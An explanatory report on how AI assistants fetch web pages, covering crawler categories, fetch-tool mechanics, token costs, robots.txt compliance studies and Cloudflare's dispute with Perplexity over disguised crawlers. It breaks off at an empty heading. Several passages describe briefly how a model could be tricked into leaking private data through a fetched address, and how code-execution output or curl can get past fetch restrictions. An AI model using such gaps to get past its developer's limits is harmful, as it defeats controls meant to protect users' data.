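# Fetching live web pages for AI assistants: how it works, how reliable it is, copyright, and instructions hidden in pages

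## Why AI assistants fetch web pages, and the kinds of crawler involved

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The model cannot access the internet by itself, so most assistants have a second program that requests a web page and passes its text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. This is usually called fetching or browsing. It lets an assistant discuss this morning's news or summarise an article given only its address. Software now reads many pages on people's behalf, and publishers, courts and security researchers are still working out the consequences.

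### Why a model's knowledge stops at a date

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that determine which words it produces. During training, the developer's software runs the model on text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction slightly. All of this text dates from before some cutoff. The weights stay fixed after training, and conversations with users do not change them. If the training text ends in January, the weights contain no information about who won an election the following November. To keep the model current through training alone, the developer would have to repeat a long and expensive process after every new event.

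Many pages published before a model's training cutoff are still worth fetching, because the model's weights hold statistical traces of pages and rarely the pages themselves. These traces are strong for facts that thousands of pages repeat, but weak for details such as one museum's opening hours or the exact wording of a contract clause.

Both problems can be solved by putting the missing text where the model can read it. The context window is all the text a model can read at one time, including the conversation, its instructions and anything fetched for it. The model computes each word of its reply from everything in that window, so a news report placed there affects the answer as directly as the question does. If the report names the November winner, the model can repeat the name. The report doesn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation without it starts from the model's old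 knowledge.

In each turn of a conversation, an AI assistant's model reads its context and writes either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request for the surrounding software to do something. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offers developers a fetch tool that works this way. The call contains the tool's name and one web address. Anthropic's servers then request the page and add its text to the context. Anthropic says the model decides when to fetch based on the prompt and the available addresses, so the user doesn't have to ask for a fetch.

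The context window has limited room, and developers pay for the text they put there by the token, which averages roughly four characters of English. Anthropic estimates that an average web page of 10 kilobytes takes about 2,500 tokens, a long page of documentation 25,000 and a research paper in PDF 125,000. Loading many pages just in case would be expensive and could fill the window, so many assistants pair fetching with a search tool that returns a list of candidate addresses to choose from.

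### Training crawlers, index crawlers and fetchers

A website's owner sees all of this as requests from programs. Each request carries a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses different names for different jobs and documents them for site owners.

GPTBot is a training crawler. It collects pages in bulk that OpenAI may use to train its models, so a page it collects today can affect answers only after a later model has trained on it. OAI-SearchBot is an index crawler, which visits pages in advance so that ChatGPT's search feature can find and link to them. ChatGPT-User is a fetcher, which requests a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question that calls for it. Anthropic divides the work in the same way.

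| | Training crawler | Index crawler | Fetcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's program | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic's program | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| What sets off a visit | the company's own collecting | the company's own indexing | a user's question |
| Where the text goes | possibly into a future model's weights | into a search index | into the context for that question |

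A publisher who wants to stay out of ChatGPT's answers but blocks only GPTBot has blocked the wrong program, since ChatGPT-User can still fetch the site's pages to answer a user's question. Some site owners treat the two programs differently. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined robots.txt, the file in which a site states which automated clients may read which pages, across the million most visited websites. In August and September 2025, 10.6% of the sites disallowed GPTBot entirely and 6.5% disallowed ChatGPT-User.

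People often confuse the three, largely because companies use the terms inconsistently. OpenAI lists ChatGPT-User in a document titled "Overview of OpenAI Crawlers", where it also explains that the program does not crawl the web automatically. Cloudflare, whose network sits between visitors and a large share of the world's websites, calls fetching "user action crawling". Its competitor Fastly distinguishes "crawlers" from "fetchers" but describes crawlers only as collectors of training text, so index crawlers don't clearly fit either category.

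The programs also overlap. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single visit for both training and search. Google and Microsoft each run one crawler, Googlebot and Bingbot respectively, for both purposes. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that such mixed-use crawlers made over 36% of the crawler requests on Cloudflare's network in June 2026. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers and has campaigned against mixed-use ones, but the overlap itself is undisputed.

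Index crawlers and fetchers are easy to confuse because the same answer, with the same links, can draw on either. Blocking OAI-SearchBot removes a site from ChatGPT's search answers, except as a bare navigational link. It does not block the fetcher, ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI says plays no part in deciding what appears in search.

Pages read only by a company's fetcher could also end up in its training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that this could happen if the company trains on its users' conversations without filtering them, because the fetched text may reappear in the chats. They raise this as an ambiguity in what a refusal covers and did not measure how often it happens.

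OpenAI rewrote its crawler descriptions on 9 December 2025. The new version dropped language applying robots.txt rules to ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Guides for site owners written before that date may therefore be out of date on this point.

### From retrieval-augmented generation to fetch tools

The practice of giving a model documents along with a question is older than ChatGPT. In 2020 Patrick Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook's AI laboratory, named it retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Their system split Wikipedia into about 21 million short passages. For each question, one neural network picked the passages most likely to help, and a second wrote an answer from the question and those passages.

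In one test, they asked the system who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018, first with a copy of Wikipedia from 2016 and then with one from 2018. The system was right about 70% of the time when the copy matched the year in question, and 12% of the time or less when it didn't. They hadn't retrained anything between the two runs, so swapping the documents was enough to bring the answers up to date.

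That system read from a fixed collection, whereas WebGPT, which OpenAI described in December 2021, used the live web. OpenAI gave GPT-3, then its main language model, a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. The company trained the model first on recordings of people doing the same task and then on people's judgements of its answers. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. WebGPT remained a research project, but today's assistants use recognisably the same loop, in which a model issues a command, software carries it out and the result returns as text.

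The technique reached the public in 2023. In February, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which used an OpenAI model to write answers from Bing's search results. ChatGPT gained browsing that spring, first for a small group of testers and then for paying subscribers. OpenAI switched the feature off on 3 July because users who asked for the full text of a URL could sometimes get it. Users had already noticed that this worked on articles behind paywalls. In its notice, OpenAI did not use the word "paywall", but said it wanted to do right by content owners. In August, it announced that site owners could use robots.txt to disallow GPTBot, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti find that the share of sites doing so rose from then on. Browsing returned to ChatGPT in late September.

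From 2025, outside developers could also build fetching into their own products. The first version of Anthropic's tool is labelled web_fetch_20250910, so it probably dates from September of that year. A version labelled February 2026 lets the model write a short program that filters a page before the text enters the context window, which saves tokens when the user needs one table from a long document.

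In the newest variant, the assistant uses a full browser instead of a separate fetcher. Muse, a personal agent from Meta, runs one inside its own virtual machine in the cloud. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that requests from such browsers on the network of DataDome, a bot-detection company, rose from 12.5 million in August 2026 to 58.2 million in September. Some of those requests went to login pages, forms and shopping carts, so these browsers now do more than read pages.

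### How much fetching goes on

The best-known growth figures come from *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025). According to a heading in the report, fetches in response to users' questions grew more than 15-fold during 2025, but the text below it says they grew more than 21-fold between January and early December. The lower figure is safer to quote. The growth started from a small base, as fetching began the year as the least common of the three purposes, and at the peak of training traffic, training crawlers made 32 times as many requests.

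The timing of the traffic supports the idea that people are behind it. Requests from ChatGPT-User followed the working week and fell between June and August, when students and many office workers were away. According to Cloudflare (2025), ChatGPT-User made nearly three quarters of all user-triggered requests in July 2025, so the growth in these requests largely reflects ChatGPT's own growth.

The evidence for 2026 is less complete, but it suggests slower and less even growth. Fastly's *AI traffic grew 6.5x faster than human traffic this year* (2026) reports that all AI requests rose about 30% from January to May, and that fetchers made 15% of AI bot requests in May. In mid-2025, fetchers made about a fifth of AI bot requests on Fastly's network. If the two figures are comparable, fetching grew more slowly than crawling over that year.

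In DataDome's data, too, most of the growth in AI traffic in 2026 comes from crawlers. *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) counts 17.7 billion requests from AI agents between April and June, 45% more than in the previous three months, yet requests from ChatGPT-User fell by 6%. Most of the increase came from Meta's training and index crawlers, which together added about 4.5 billion requests. Pogorelec reports that the total rose by another 41.5% in the third quarter, to nearly 25 billion requests, half of them from Meta's two crawlers.

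SEOmator's *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (2026) puts Cloudflare's October 2026 split at 43.6% training, 39.3% mixed purpose and 11.6% search, which leaves at most 5.5% for fetchers. That looks far below Fastly's 15%, but much of the gap may come from what is counted in the total. Cloudflare includes mixed-purpose crawlers such as Googlebot and Bingbot, and excluding them raises the ceiling for fetchers to about 9%. Cloudflare's shares also need careful handling because, as TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) found, the company relabelled the series twice in three months.

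Publishers tend to care more about how this traffic compares with their human readership. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in the last months of 2025, up from one for every 200 at the start of the year. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports from the same data that visits by bots retrieving pages for answers rose by around 33% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while training crawls fell by around 15%. Some individual publishers see about one AI visit for every ten human ones, according to DataDome, quoted in Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* (2026).

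All these counts miss some fetching because they depend on recognising the visitor. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, set up their own websites and asked commercial AI services questions about the pages. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers identified themselves by name. The fetcher from xAI, the maker of Grok, identified itself as an ordinary web browser and sent a median of six requests per question, compared with one for each of the other two. Anyone sorting a server log by declared name would count those six requests as human visits.

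Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answer some users from pages already fetched for others, so the number of requests does not match the number of questions and can fall while use of the service rises. This may partly explain what happened to ChatGPT-User in the second quarter of 2026, since the number of people clicking through from ChatGPT to websites grew by 17% over the same months.

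*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that looking things up accounts for one in five consumer messages to ChatGPT, about as many as writing does. An earlier study found that the share rose from 14% to 24% in one year, but the newer data show a smaller rise.

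## From a requested address to text in the model's next turn

A user asks an assistant whether a museum opens on Sundays and pastes in the address of the museum's visitor page. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide for developers building on Claude, describes what happens to the request from start to finish.

### One fetch, step by step

The developer's software sends the user's message and a list of tools the model may call to Anthropic's API, the interface through which outside programs use Claude. According to Anthropic, Claude fetches when the conversation contains an address, or when the user names a particular document and the developer has switched on a search tool that can find it. Claude answers an open-ended question about good programming practice without fetching.

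The museum question points to a page, so Claude writes a tool call. Simplified, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "id": "call_1",
  "name": "web_fetch",
  "input": { "url": "example.com/visit" }
}
```

Software on Anthropic's servers checks the call before anything goes out to the web. A newer edition of the guide in Chinese, Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, lists the reasons for refusing a call. The address may be malformed, longer than 250 characters or absent from the earlier conversation. The developer may have blocked the site, the site's robots.txt may disallow the visit, or the address may lead into a private network. The model may also have reached the developer's limit on fetches for one answer. Anthropic sets no limit by default, but failed attempts count towards any limit the developer sets.

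If the call passes, the fetcher requests the page. The tool accepts only plain text, HTML (the format of ordinary web pages) and PDF. The software extracts the text, cuts it if it exceeds the developer's size limit, and adds it to the conversation as a tool result:

```json
{
  "tool_use_id": "call_1",
  "url": "example.com/visit",
  "title": "Plan your visit",
  "text": "Open Tuesday to Sunday, 10:00 to 17:00 ...",
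  "retrieved_at": "2026-12-04T10:30:00Z"
}
```

The identifier matches the result to the call. In its next turn, the model receives the user's question, its own call and this result together, and can now answer that the museum opens on Sundays. If the page had given only weekday hours and a link to a calendar, the model could have called the tool again with the calendar's address. The steps repeat until the model writes a reply instead of another call.

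A failed fetch also returns a result, with an error code in place of the page's text. Claude receives the code and continues, perhaps by trying another page or telling the user that it could not open this one. The API still returns status code 200 (success) for the whole request, so a developer who monitors only status codes will miss the failure and may not realise that the assistant answered without the page.

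All of this usually happens inside a single request from the developer. Anthropic explains that, for the tools it runs itself, its servers carry out the operation and return the output to the model before the developer receives anything. If the loop runs for a long time, Anthropic may pause it and return an unfinished response, which the developer's software has to send back to continue. Developers can also write their own fetch tool. The model's part stays the same, but the developer's program does the checking, requesting and extracting.

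### Three companies' designs

Anthropic's fetch tool only turns an address into text, and a separate search tool finds addresses. The fetch tool may return a copy from an earlier fetch unless the developer sets `use_cache` to false. That setting makes the user wait longer. Citations are off by default. When they are on, the answer includes the exact position in the fetched text of each passage it relies on.

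Google's *URL context* describes a tool for Gemini that retrieves pages whose addresses are in the prompt, for example to compare the recipes on two pages. For each address, the tool first looks for a copy in Google's web index. It requests the live page only if the index has no copy, for example because the page is very new. Google gives speed, cost and access to current information as reasons for this order.

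Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether the tool fetches live pages. A second guide titled *URL context*, for Google's app-development platform Firebase, describes the live request but then lists among the tool's limitations that it does not fetch live pages. Under either statement, the model reads Google's copy of any page already in the index, and that copy may be out of date.

OpenAI combines searching and reading in one tool, which lets the model run a search, open a page or look for something within a page, much as WebGPT could in 2021. Only reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, can open pages or search within them. Finding a phrase presumably spares the model from reading the rest of the page, but OpenAI's guide gives no figure for how much text each action returns.

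Developers have only loose control over how much text OpenAI's tool supplies. They can choose a low, medium or high setting, but these don't correspond to exact numbers of tokens. A standard cap also limits the text that searches return, and long research tasks can stop early when they reach it. Developers can remove the cap, but this makes answers slower and more expensive. OpenAI still limits the context for web search to 128,000 tokens, even on models with larger context windows.

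| | Anthropic's web fetch | Google's URL context | OpenAI's web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | fetches a given address | reads addresses in the prompt | searches, opens pages, finds text in them |
| Live page or copy | may use a copy unless `use_cache` is false | index copy first, live page if there is none | live access unless `external_web_access` is false |
| Limits on amount | `max_uses` for fetches, `max_content_tokens` for text | 20 addresses per request, 34 MB each | `search_context_size`, `return_token_budget`, 128,000-token search context |
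| Limits on sites | a list of allowed or of blocked sites | Google's own safety check | up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked sites |
| What the developer gets back | the text and the time of retrieval | each address and whether retrieval worked | citations and, on request, every address consulted |

Google's 34 MB limit does little to control spending, because 34 MB of plain text would be 8.5 million tokens at four bytes a token. Anthropic's `max_content_tokens` is a much finer control, but it applies only to text. A developer who sets it to 25,000 can still receive a PDF research paper that uses 125,000 tokens.

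The last row of the table matters most when an answer is wrong. *Platform Comparisons*, an independent tester's survey of such tools, finds that only Anthropic's API includes the raw fetch result in its response. With that text, a developer can tell whether the fetch returned only part of the page or the model misread a complete one. Google's status line shows that retrieval succeeded but not what the model received.

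OpenAI's *Web search*, the guide to the company's newer Agents API, describes three modes: live, cached (which uses copies of pages) and disabled. It also says that a prompt cannot switch the tool on, so if the developer has left web search out, asking the assistant to look something up will not trigger it.

### Who may choose the address

An address can come from the user, from a search result or from the model itself, which can write a plausible address from memory or invent one. Anthropic's fetch tool accepts only addresses that have already appeared in a user's message, in the output of the developer's own tools, or in the results of an earlier search or fetch. This restriction makes it harder for someone to trick the model into sending out private data inside an address.

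Under this rule, if Claude knows a page's address only from training, it has to find the page through a search before it can fetch it. The tool also rejects addresses that appear only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer writes for the assistant. A company's support assistant therefore cannot open help pages that are listed only there. Anthropic advises developers to repeat such addresses in a user message.

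The rule also has a gap when the developer has given Claude a tool that runs code. Claude can write a program that prints an address, and once the tool returns the printed text, the address counts as one from the developer's tools. A setting called `url_sources` lets developers prevent this by excluding the output of a particular tool or of all their tools. Every permitted source is on by default, so developers have to make this change themselves.

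Google's tool reads pages at addresses the user supplies, and can also take addresses from search results if the developer enables Google Search. Google says the tool does not follow links on those pages. With Anthropic's tool, links in a fetched page can be fetched next. If a user supplies only the museum's home page, Claude could therefore follow a link to find the opening hours, while Gemini would need a search or the exact address.

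With OpenAI's tool, the user often supplies no address. In a recorded example from September 2026, an agent was asked to search NASA's website for why Mars looks red. The prompt named the site but no page, and the answer cited NASA's "Mars Facts". A developer who wants to guarantee that the text comes from NASA would have to add the site to the list of allowed domains, because a prompt alone doesn't restrict which sites the tool uses.

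Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, has a looser rule. Its documentation says the address can come from the user or from Claude. By default, a classifier (a program that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable) reviews each fetch and can block it. In stricter modes, the software asks the user for permission. Blocking a site in the fetch tool may not stop Claude from reaching it with a command-line program such as curl.

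### Having a second model read the page

Unlike the designs described so far, Claude Code usually doesn't show the full page to the model that is talking to the user. That model sends a question along with the address, and a separate model call reads the page and returns only the answer.

*Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) describes how Claude Code fetched web pages in October 2025. Its fetch tool required an address of up to 2,000 characters and a question. The tool checked the site against a list of forbidden domains, fetched the page and converted the HTML to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. It then trimmed large pages and passed the text and the question to Haiku, Anthropic's small and fast model. Haiku's answer became the tool result. The tool kept each page for 15 minutes, so it could answer another question in that time without visiting the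 site again.

Recent versions of Claude Code use a subagent for this work when the user is signed in with a Claude account. A subagent is a model with its own context window, so the page takes up space there instead of in the main window. The subagent normally runs on Haiku too. When it finishes, the main conversation may show that Claude received only a few dozen bytes.

The drawback, Anthropic warns, is that Claude's reply can leave out anything on the page that Claude did not ask about. Suppose Claude asks whether the museum opens on Sundays, and the page also has a notice that the building will close for repairs next week. The small model might mention the notice, or it might just answer "yes", in which case the notice never reaches the main model. The main model also cannot catch the small model's mistakes without going back to the page. Users of the terminal version can press a key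 combination to see what Claude asked and the answer it received.

Some developers provide both designs and let the model choose. An open-source agent on git.secluded.site has one tool that returns a page as it is and another that has a small model process it first. The instructions recommend the plain tool as faster and cheaper when the model needs only the raw content. The fetch itself is faster and cheaper because it involves no extra model call, but over a long conversation the plain tool can cost far more, since the main model has to read the page again at every turn.

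### The token arithmetic of three pages

A question might need three pages, with 8 KB, 40 KB and 150 KB of extracted text. At four bytes a token, they come to 2,000, 10,000 and 37,500 tokens, or 49,500 in all. Anthropic doesn't charge for the fetch itself, but the developer pays for every token the model reads.

The total depends on how often the model reads each page. If it fetches them one at a time, starting with the smallest, the first page is still in the context when the others arrive:

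| Turn | Pages in the context | Page tokens read | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | a call for the 8 KB page |
| 2 | 8 KB | 2,000 | a call for the 40 KB page |
| 3 | 8 KB and 40 KB | 12,000 | a call for the 150 KB page |
| 4 | all three | 49,500 | the answer |

The three pages total 49,500 tokens, but the model has read 63,500 tokens of page text because it rereads the earlier pages after each fetch. If it had fetched the largest page first and the smallest last, it would have read 37,500, then 47,500, then 49,500 tokens, for a total of 134,500, more than twice as many. If the model requests all three pages at once, it reads each only once before answering.

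Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for that model. Without a discount, the sequence in the table costs about 51 cents and the reverse order costs $1.08. Both figures leave out the user's question, the system prompt and the model's output, which are small compared with the pages.

A size limit reduces the bill by leaving text out. With `max_content_tokens` at 25,000, the two smaller pages are included in full and the largest loses 12,500 tokens, or 50 KB. The model receives 37,000 tokens of page text in total. If the tool cuts from the end, as is normal, the model doesn't receive the last third of the largest page, even if the answer is there. A limit of 10,000 would keep only 40 KB of that page's 150 KB. The sample value in Anthropic's guide, 100,000, would cut nothing from these pages.

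More of the cost may come after the answer, because the software sends the model the whole conversation again, including the pages, with each follow-up question. Anthropic says search results count as input tokens both while Claude works on an answer and in the later conversation. Fetched pages that stay in the context are billed the same way. Five follow-up questions, each answered without a new fetch, would add five readings of 49,500 tokens, or 247,500 tokens in total. That would cost another $1.98, even if the user only asks for a shorter version of the first answer.

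Prompt caching makes these repeated readings cheaper. The provider stores its processing of the early part of a conversation and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour. On Fable 5.2, reading stored text costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price. If the provider stores the three pages at the first follow-up, that follow-up costs about 50 cents and each of the other four costs about one cent, for a total of 53 cents instead of $1.98. If the user waits too long between questions, the stored text expires and the developer has to pay to store it again.

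Caching lowers the price but leaves the pages in the context window, where they still take up 49,500 tokens. To free the space, the software has to remove them. Anthropic offers developers context editing, which clears old tool results, and compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. Removing just the 150 KB page after the first answer would cut each later reading from 49,500 tokens to 12,000. If the user then asks about something on that page, the model has to fetch it again or rely on what it wrote earlier.

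The second-model design avoids most of this build-up. If the small model returns 300 tokens about each page, the main model reads 300, 600 and then 900 tokens to reach the answer, a total of 1,800 instead of 63,500. For each follow-up question, it rereads 900 tokens of page material instead of 49,500. The small model still reads the full 49,500 tokens, but at a lower price and only once, unless a follow-up asks for something that its answers left out.

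## Whether a site can refuse, slow or charge the fetcher

Fetching a page uses tokens that the developer pays for and a server that the publisher pays for. Many publishers also depend on human visitors for advertising or subscriptions, and an assistant's answer can replace a visit. Some site owners therefore want to block fetchers, limit how often they request pages, or charge them. They usually start with robots.txt, a convention that dates from 1994.

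### What robots.txt can express

A site publishes the file at a fixed address, such as example.com/robots.txt. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, turned the convention into a formal standard called RFC 9309. The file consists of groups of rules, each headed by the name of a program:

```
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
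Disallow: /archive/
```

This file disallows the whole site for ChatGPT-User. The group marked with an asterisk applies to every program without its own group and disallows only the archive.

*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the matching rules in detail, and they can have effects that site owners don't expect. A program with its own group ignores the asterisk group entirely. If the owner of this site added a group that disallowed only /drafts/ for Claude-User, the rules would then allow Claude-User to fetch the archive. A missing robots.txt file places no restrictions on anyone, and under the standard neither does a refusal such as 403 Forbidden. If a firewall answers a fetcher's request for robots.txt with a 403, the standard therefore permits that fetcher to request any page on the site.

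The robots.txt standard, RFC 9309, does not force programs to comply, and it states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". Chowdhury (2026) points out in *terms.txt* that robots.txt also provides no way to state a price or a licence, or to verify that a client calling itself GPTBot really is GPTBot.

### Whether a fetch for one user counts as crawling

RFC 9309 defines rules for crawlers, which it describes as automated clients. As Chen and colleagues observe, it does not mention fetches that a user triggers, and AI companies handle these fetches differently.

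OpenAI says "robots.txt rules may not apply" to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because users initiate its visits. Google says its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules" for the same reason. These fetchers include the one for NotebookLM, Google's research tool, and Google-Agent, which agents on Google's servers use to browse and act for people. Perplexity, whose answer engine writes replies from web pages, takes the same position on its fetcher, Perplexity-User, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

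Anthropic says all three of its bots, including Claude-User, honour robots.txt. It supports Crawl-delay, a non-standard line that sets the minimum seconds between visits, and says it will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs. The browsers that Anthropic hosts for Claude to use have a separate policy. Chen and colleagues found no stated position either way in xAI's documentation.

The argument for the exemption is that fetching a page for a user is like opening it in a browser. Nobody expects a person using Chrome to check robots.txt first, and if the same person pastes the museum's address into an assistant, they want the same page through a different program. Google compares its fetchers to wget, a command-line tool that downloads a page when someone asks for it. Google's list of fetchers also includes a program that reads pages aloud, and it would be odd for a rule about crawlers to block that. Perplexity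 made the argument publicly in 2025. Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet* quotes it as saying that its agents "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific" and use the content at once to answer that person.

The case against treating a fetcher like a browser is that a browser shows the person the page, along with its advertisements and links, whereas a fetcher gives the page to software and the person may never see it. Chen and colleagues think this arguably brings fetchers under robots.txt. The content isn't always for one person either, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also answer other users from stored copies. Often the user hasn't named a site, and the model picks the pages. One question can set off 10 to 40 fetches, according to a 2026 study by Sayyid-Ali and colleagues that Chen and colleagues cite.

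The comparison with a browser is convincing when the assistant fetches a single page from an address the user supplied, but much weaker when it reads dozens of pages to answer an open question. That looks more like a search engine's work, done on demand. OpenAI's wording covers both cases.

### What fetchers did on two test servers

Chen and colleagues designed *Fetch, Read, Reuse* to observe what the fetchers do rather than rely on what the companies say. Between 15 September and 10 November 2026, they ran two web servers with identical content. One was behind Cloudflare's network with caching switched off, so every request reached the researchers' own machine. The other was connected directly to the internet, to check that Cloudflare had not caused the results.

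In each test, the researchers sent a service one address and one question. Every page contained unguessable codes generated from a secret key, and the question asked for one of them. A correct code proved that the service had read the page rather than answered from memory. The researchers also gave each service an address with a different tag, so they could recognise its requests in the server log even if its fetcher gave a misleading name or came from an unfamiliar network.

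The main tests used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 and xAI's grok-4.3 through their APIs, usually with at least three runs each. The researchers reported Google's Gemini separately because its tool worked only intermittently on their servers. They also typed questions by hand into ten consumer apps: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Le Chat, Qwen, Meta AI, Perplexity and Copilot.

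| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name given in the request | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | an ordinary browser on a Mac |
| Median requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Networks the requests came from | 1 | 2 | about 1,260 |
| Requests for robots.txt | none | within the hour before 99.9% of page requests | none traceable |
| Response to "unavailable, retry after 10 seconds" | retried too soon | did not retry | 5 to 7 overlapping requests |
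| Response to "too many requests, retry after 10 seconds" | did not retry | did not retry | 5 to 7 overlapping requests |
| Redirects followed in an endless loop | 1 | 9 | 57 to 77 |

Claude-User read robots.txt in the second before its first page request. It then kept its copy for 60 to 70 minutes, so a new rule can take about an hour to take effect.

Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, which goes slightly further than their test supports. The file on both servers allowed every program to read every page, so the study did not test whether a fetcher would obey a restriction. The researchers based their conclusion on finding no requests for the file that they could attribute to either company's fetcher. This is fairly strong evidence for OpenAI, because a fetcher cannot follow rules it has not read, although in principle it could use a copy collected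 by another OpenAI crawler. The evidence is weaker for xAI, because the researchers recognised its fetcher by a tag in the page's address and could not add a tag to the address of robots.txt. If xAI's fetcher had requested the file under a browser's name, they could not have distinguished it from any other visitor.

The study likewise shows only that Anthropic's Claude-User reads robots.txt, not that it obeys it. Willison (2025), a developer who tried the feature when it came out, wrote that it "appears to obey robots.txt". Of the ten consumer apps, one requested robots.txt before the page, five did not, two gave unclear results, and two never fetched the page.

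An overloaded server can tell a client how many seconds to wait by sending a `Retry-After` header with an error code. Clients can ignore the header, and no service waited the ten seconds it specified and then tried again. Anthropic's fetcher sent one request and gave up, which spares the server further work but means that a temporary error can leave the user without the page. OpenAI's sent three or four requests when the page was unavailable, without waiting long enough. xAI's sent its usual burst of requests, as it did even for pages that didn't exist, so the researchers could not tell whether any of them were retries.

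### Fetchers on pages that disallow them

In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites whose robots.txt named it, according to TollBit figures from site logs reported by Search Engine Journal. Youbot and ByteDance's Bytespider had similar rates, but ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on the largest number of sites.

TollBit counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy, so its data on OpenAI mostly confirm what OpenAI already states in its documentation. TollBit also has a commercial interest. Its figures cover only bots it can identify, which creates errors in both directions. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues that attributes some apparent non-compliance to spoofing, where a program uses a well-known bot's name.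 The count also misses disguised fetchers such as xAI's.

OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, seems to have stopped checking robots.txt. When Cloudflare tested ChatGPT in August 2025, ChatGPT-User requested the file and stopped when the file disallowed it. OpenAI revised its documentation that December, and by the autumn of 2026 Chen and colleagues saw no requests for robots.txt. Compliance studies that use data from before the change may no longer describe the current fetcher.

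Some kinds of site restrict AI programs more often than others. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues collected robots.txt files from 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, classified using an independent organisation's credibility ratings. They found that 60% of the reputable sites fully disallowed at least one AI program, and between 40% and 50% restricted ChatGPT-User. Only 9.1% of the misinformation sites disallowed any AI program. Software start-ups also rarely block AI programs, since their websites exist to attract attention. Mehri and colleagues, who sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, read the files of 569 such sites in October 2026 and found that five blocked a fetcher and 18 blocked a training crawler.

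A fetcher that obeys robots.txt therefore loses access to many of the better news sites but hardly any of the worst. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues worry about the effect on training data, but the loss affects an assistant answering questions about this morning's news at least as directly. This gives companies a respectable reason to ignore the file, as well as a selfish one. Among European sites in TollBit's data, the most commonly disallowed fetcher is ChatGPT-User, which is also the least likely to comply, while only 9% of sites disallow Claude-User.

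### Cloudflare's case against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around sites' blocks, a more serious charge than ignoring robots.txt. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues report complaints from customers who had disallowed Perplexity's two declared bots in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules. Perplexity could still describe their pages.

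Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed. It disallowed all bots in robots.txt, blocked Perplexity's declared bots at the firewall, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity answered with details of their content. According to Cloudflare, when a site refused the declared bot, new requests arrived that identified themselves as Chrome on a Mac, came from addresses outside Perplexity's published list, and moved between networks. Cloudflare estimated that there were 3 to 6 million of these requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared bots. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised requests.

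Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had either misread the traffic or wanted publicity. According to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*, Perplexity said that the millions of requests came from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service, and that it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. Montti reports that Perplexity also argued that Cloudflare could not tell a helpful assistant from a malicious scraper and so risked blocking legitimate services.

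Both companies had money at stake, and Cloudflare had launched a campaign for publishers' control of their content a month earlier. The number of requests is uncertain because Cloudflare attributed them using machine learning and network signals that outsiders cannot check. The experiment on the new domains is harder to dismiss. Even if BrowserBase made only 45,000 requests a day for Perplexity, a few would have been enough to read the test pages, and those sites' firewalls had refused Perplexity by name. A user's request for a page may be a good reason to skip robots.txt, but it does not justify returning under another name after a refusal.

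Cloudflare has since accepted part of Perplexity's premise. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* calls a program that fetches for a person "truly a user's agent". The company wants such agents to cooperate with site owners and the web to become "payable".

### How much load fetchers add

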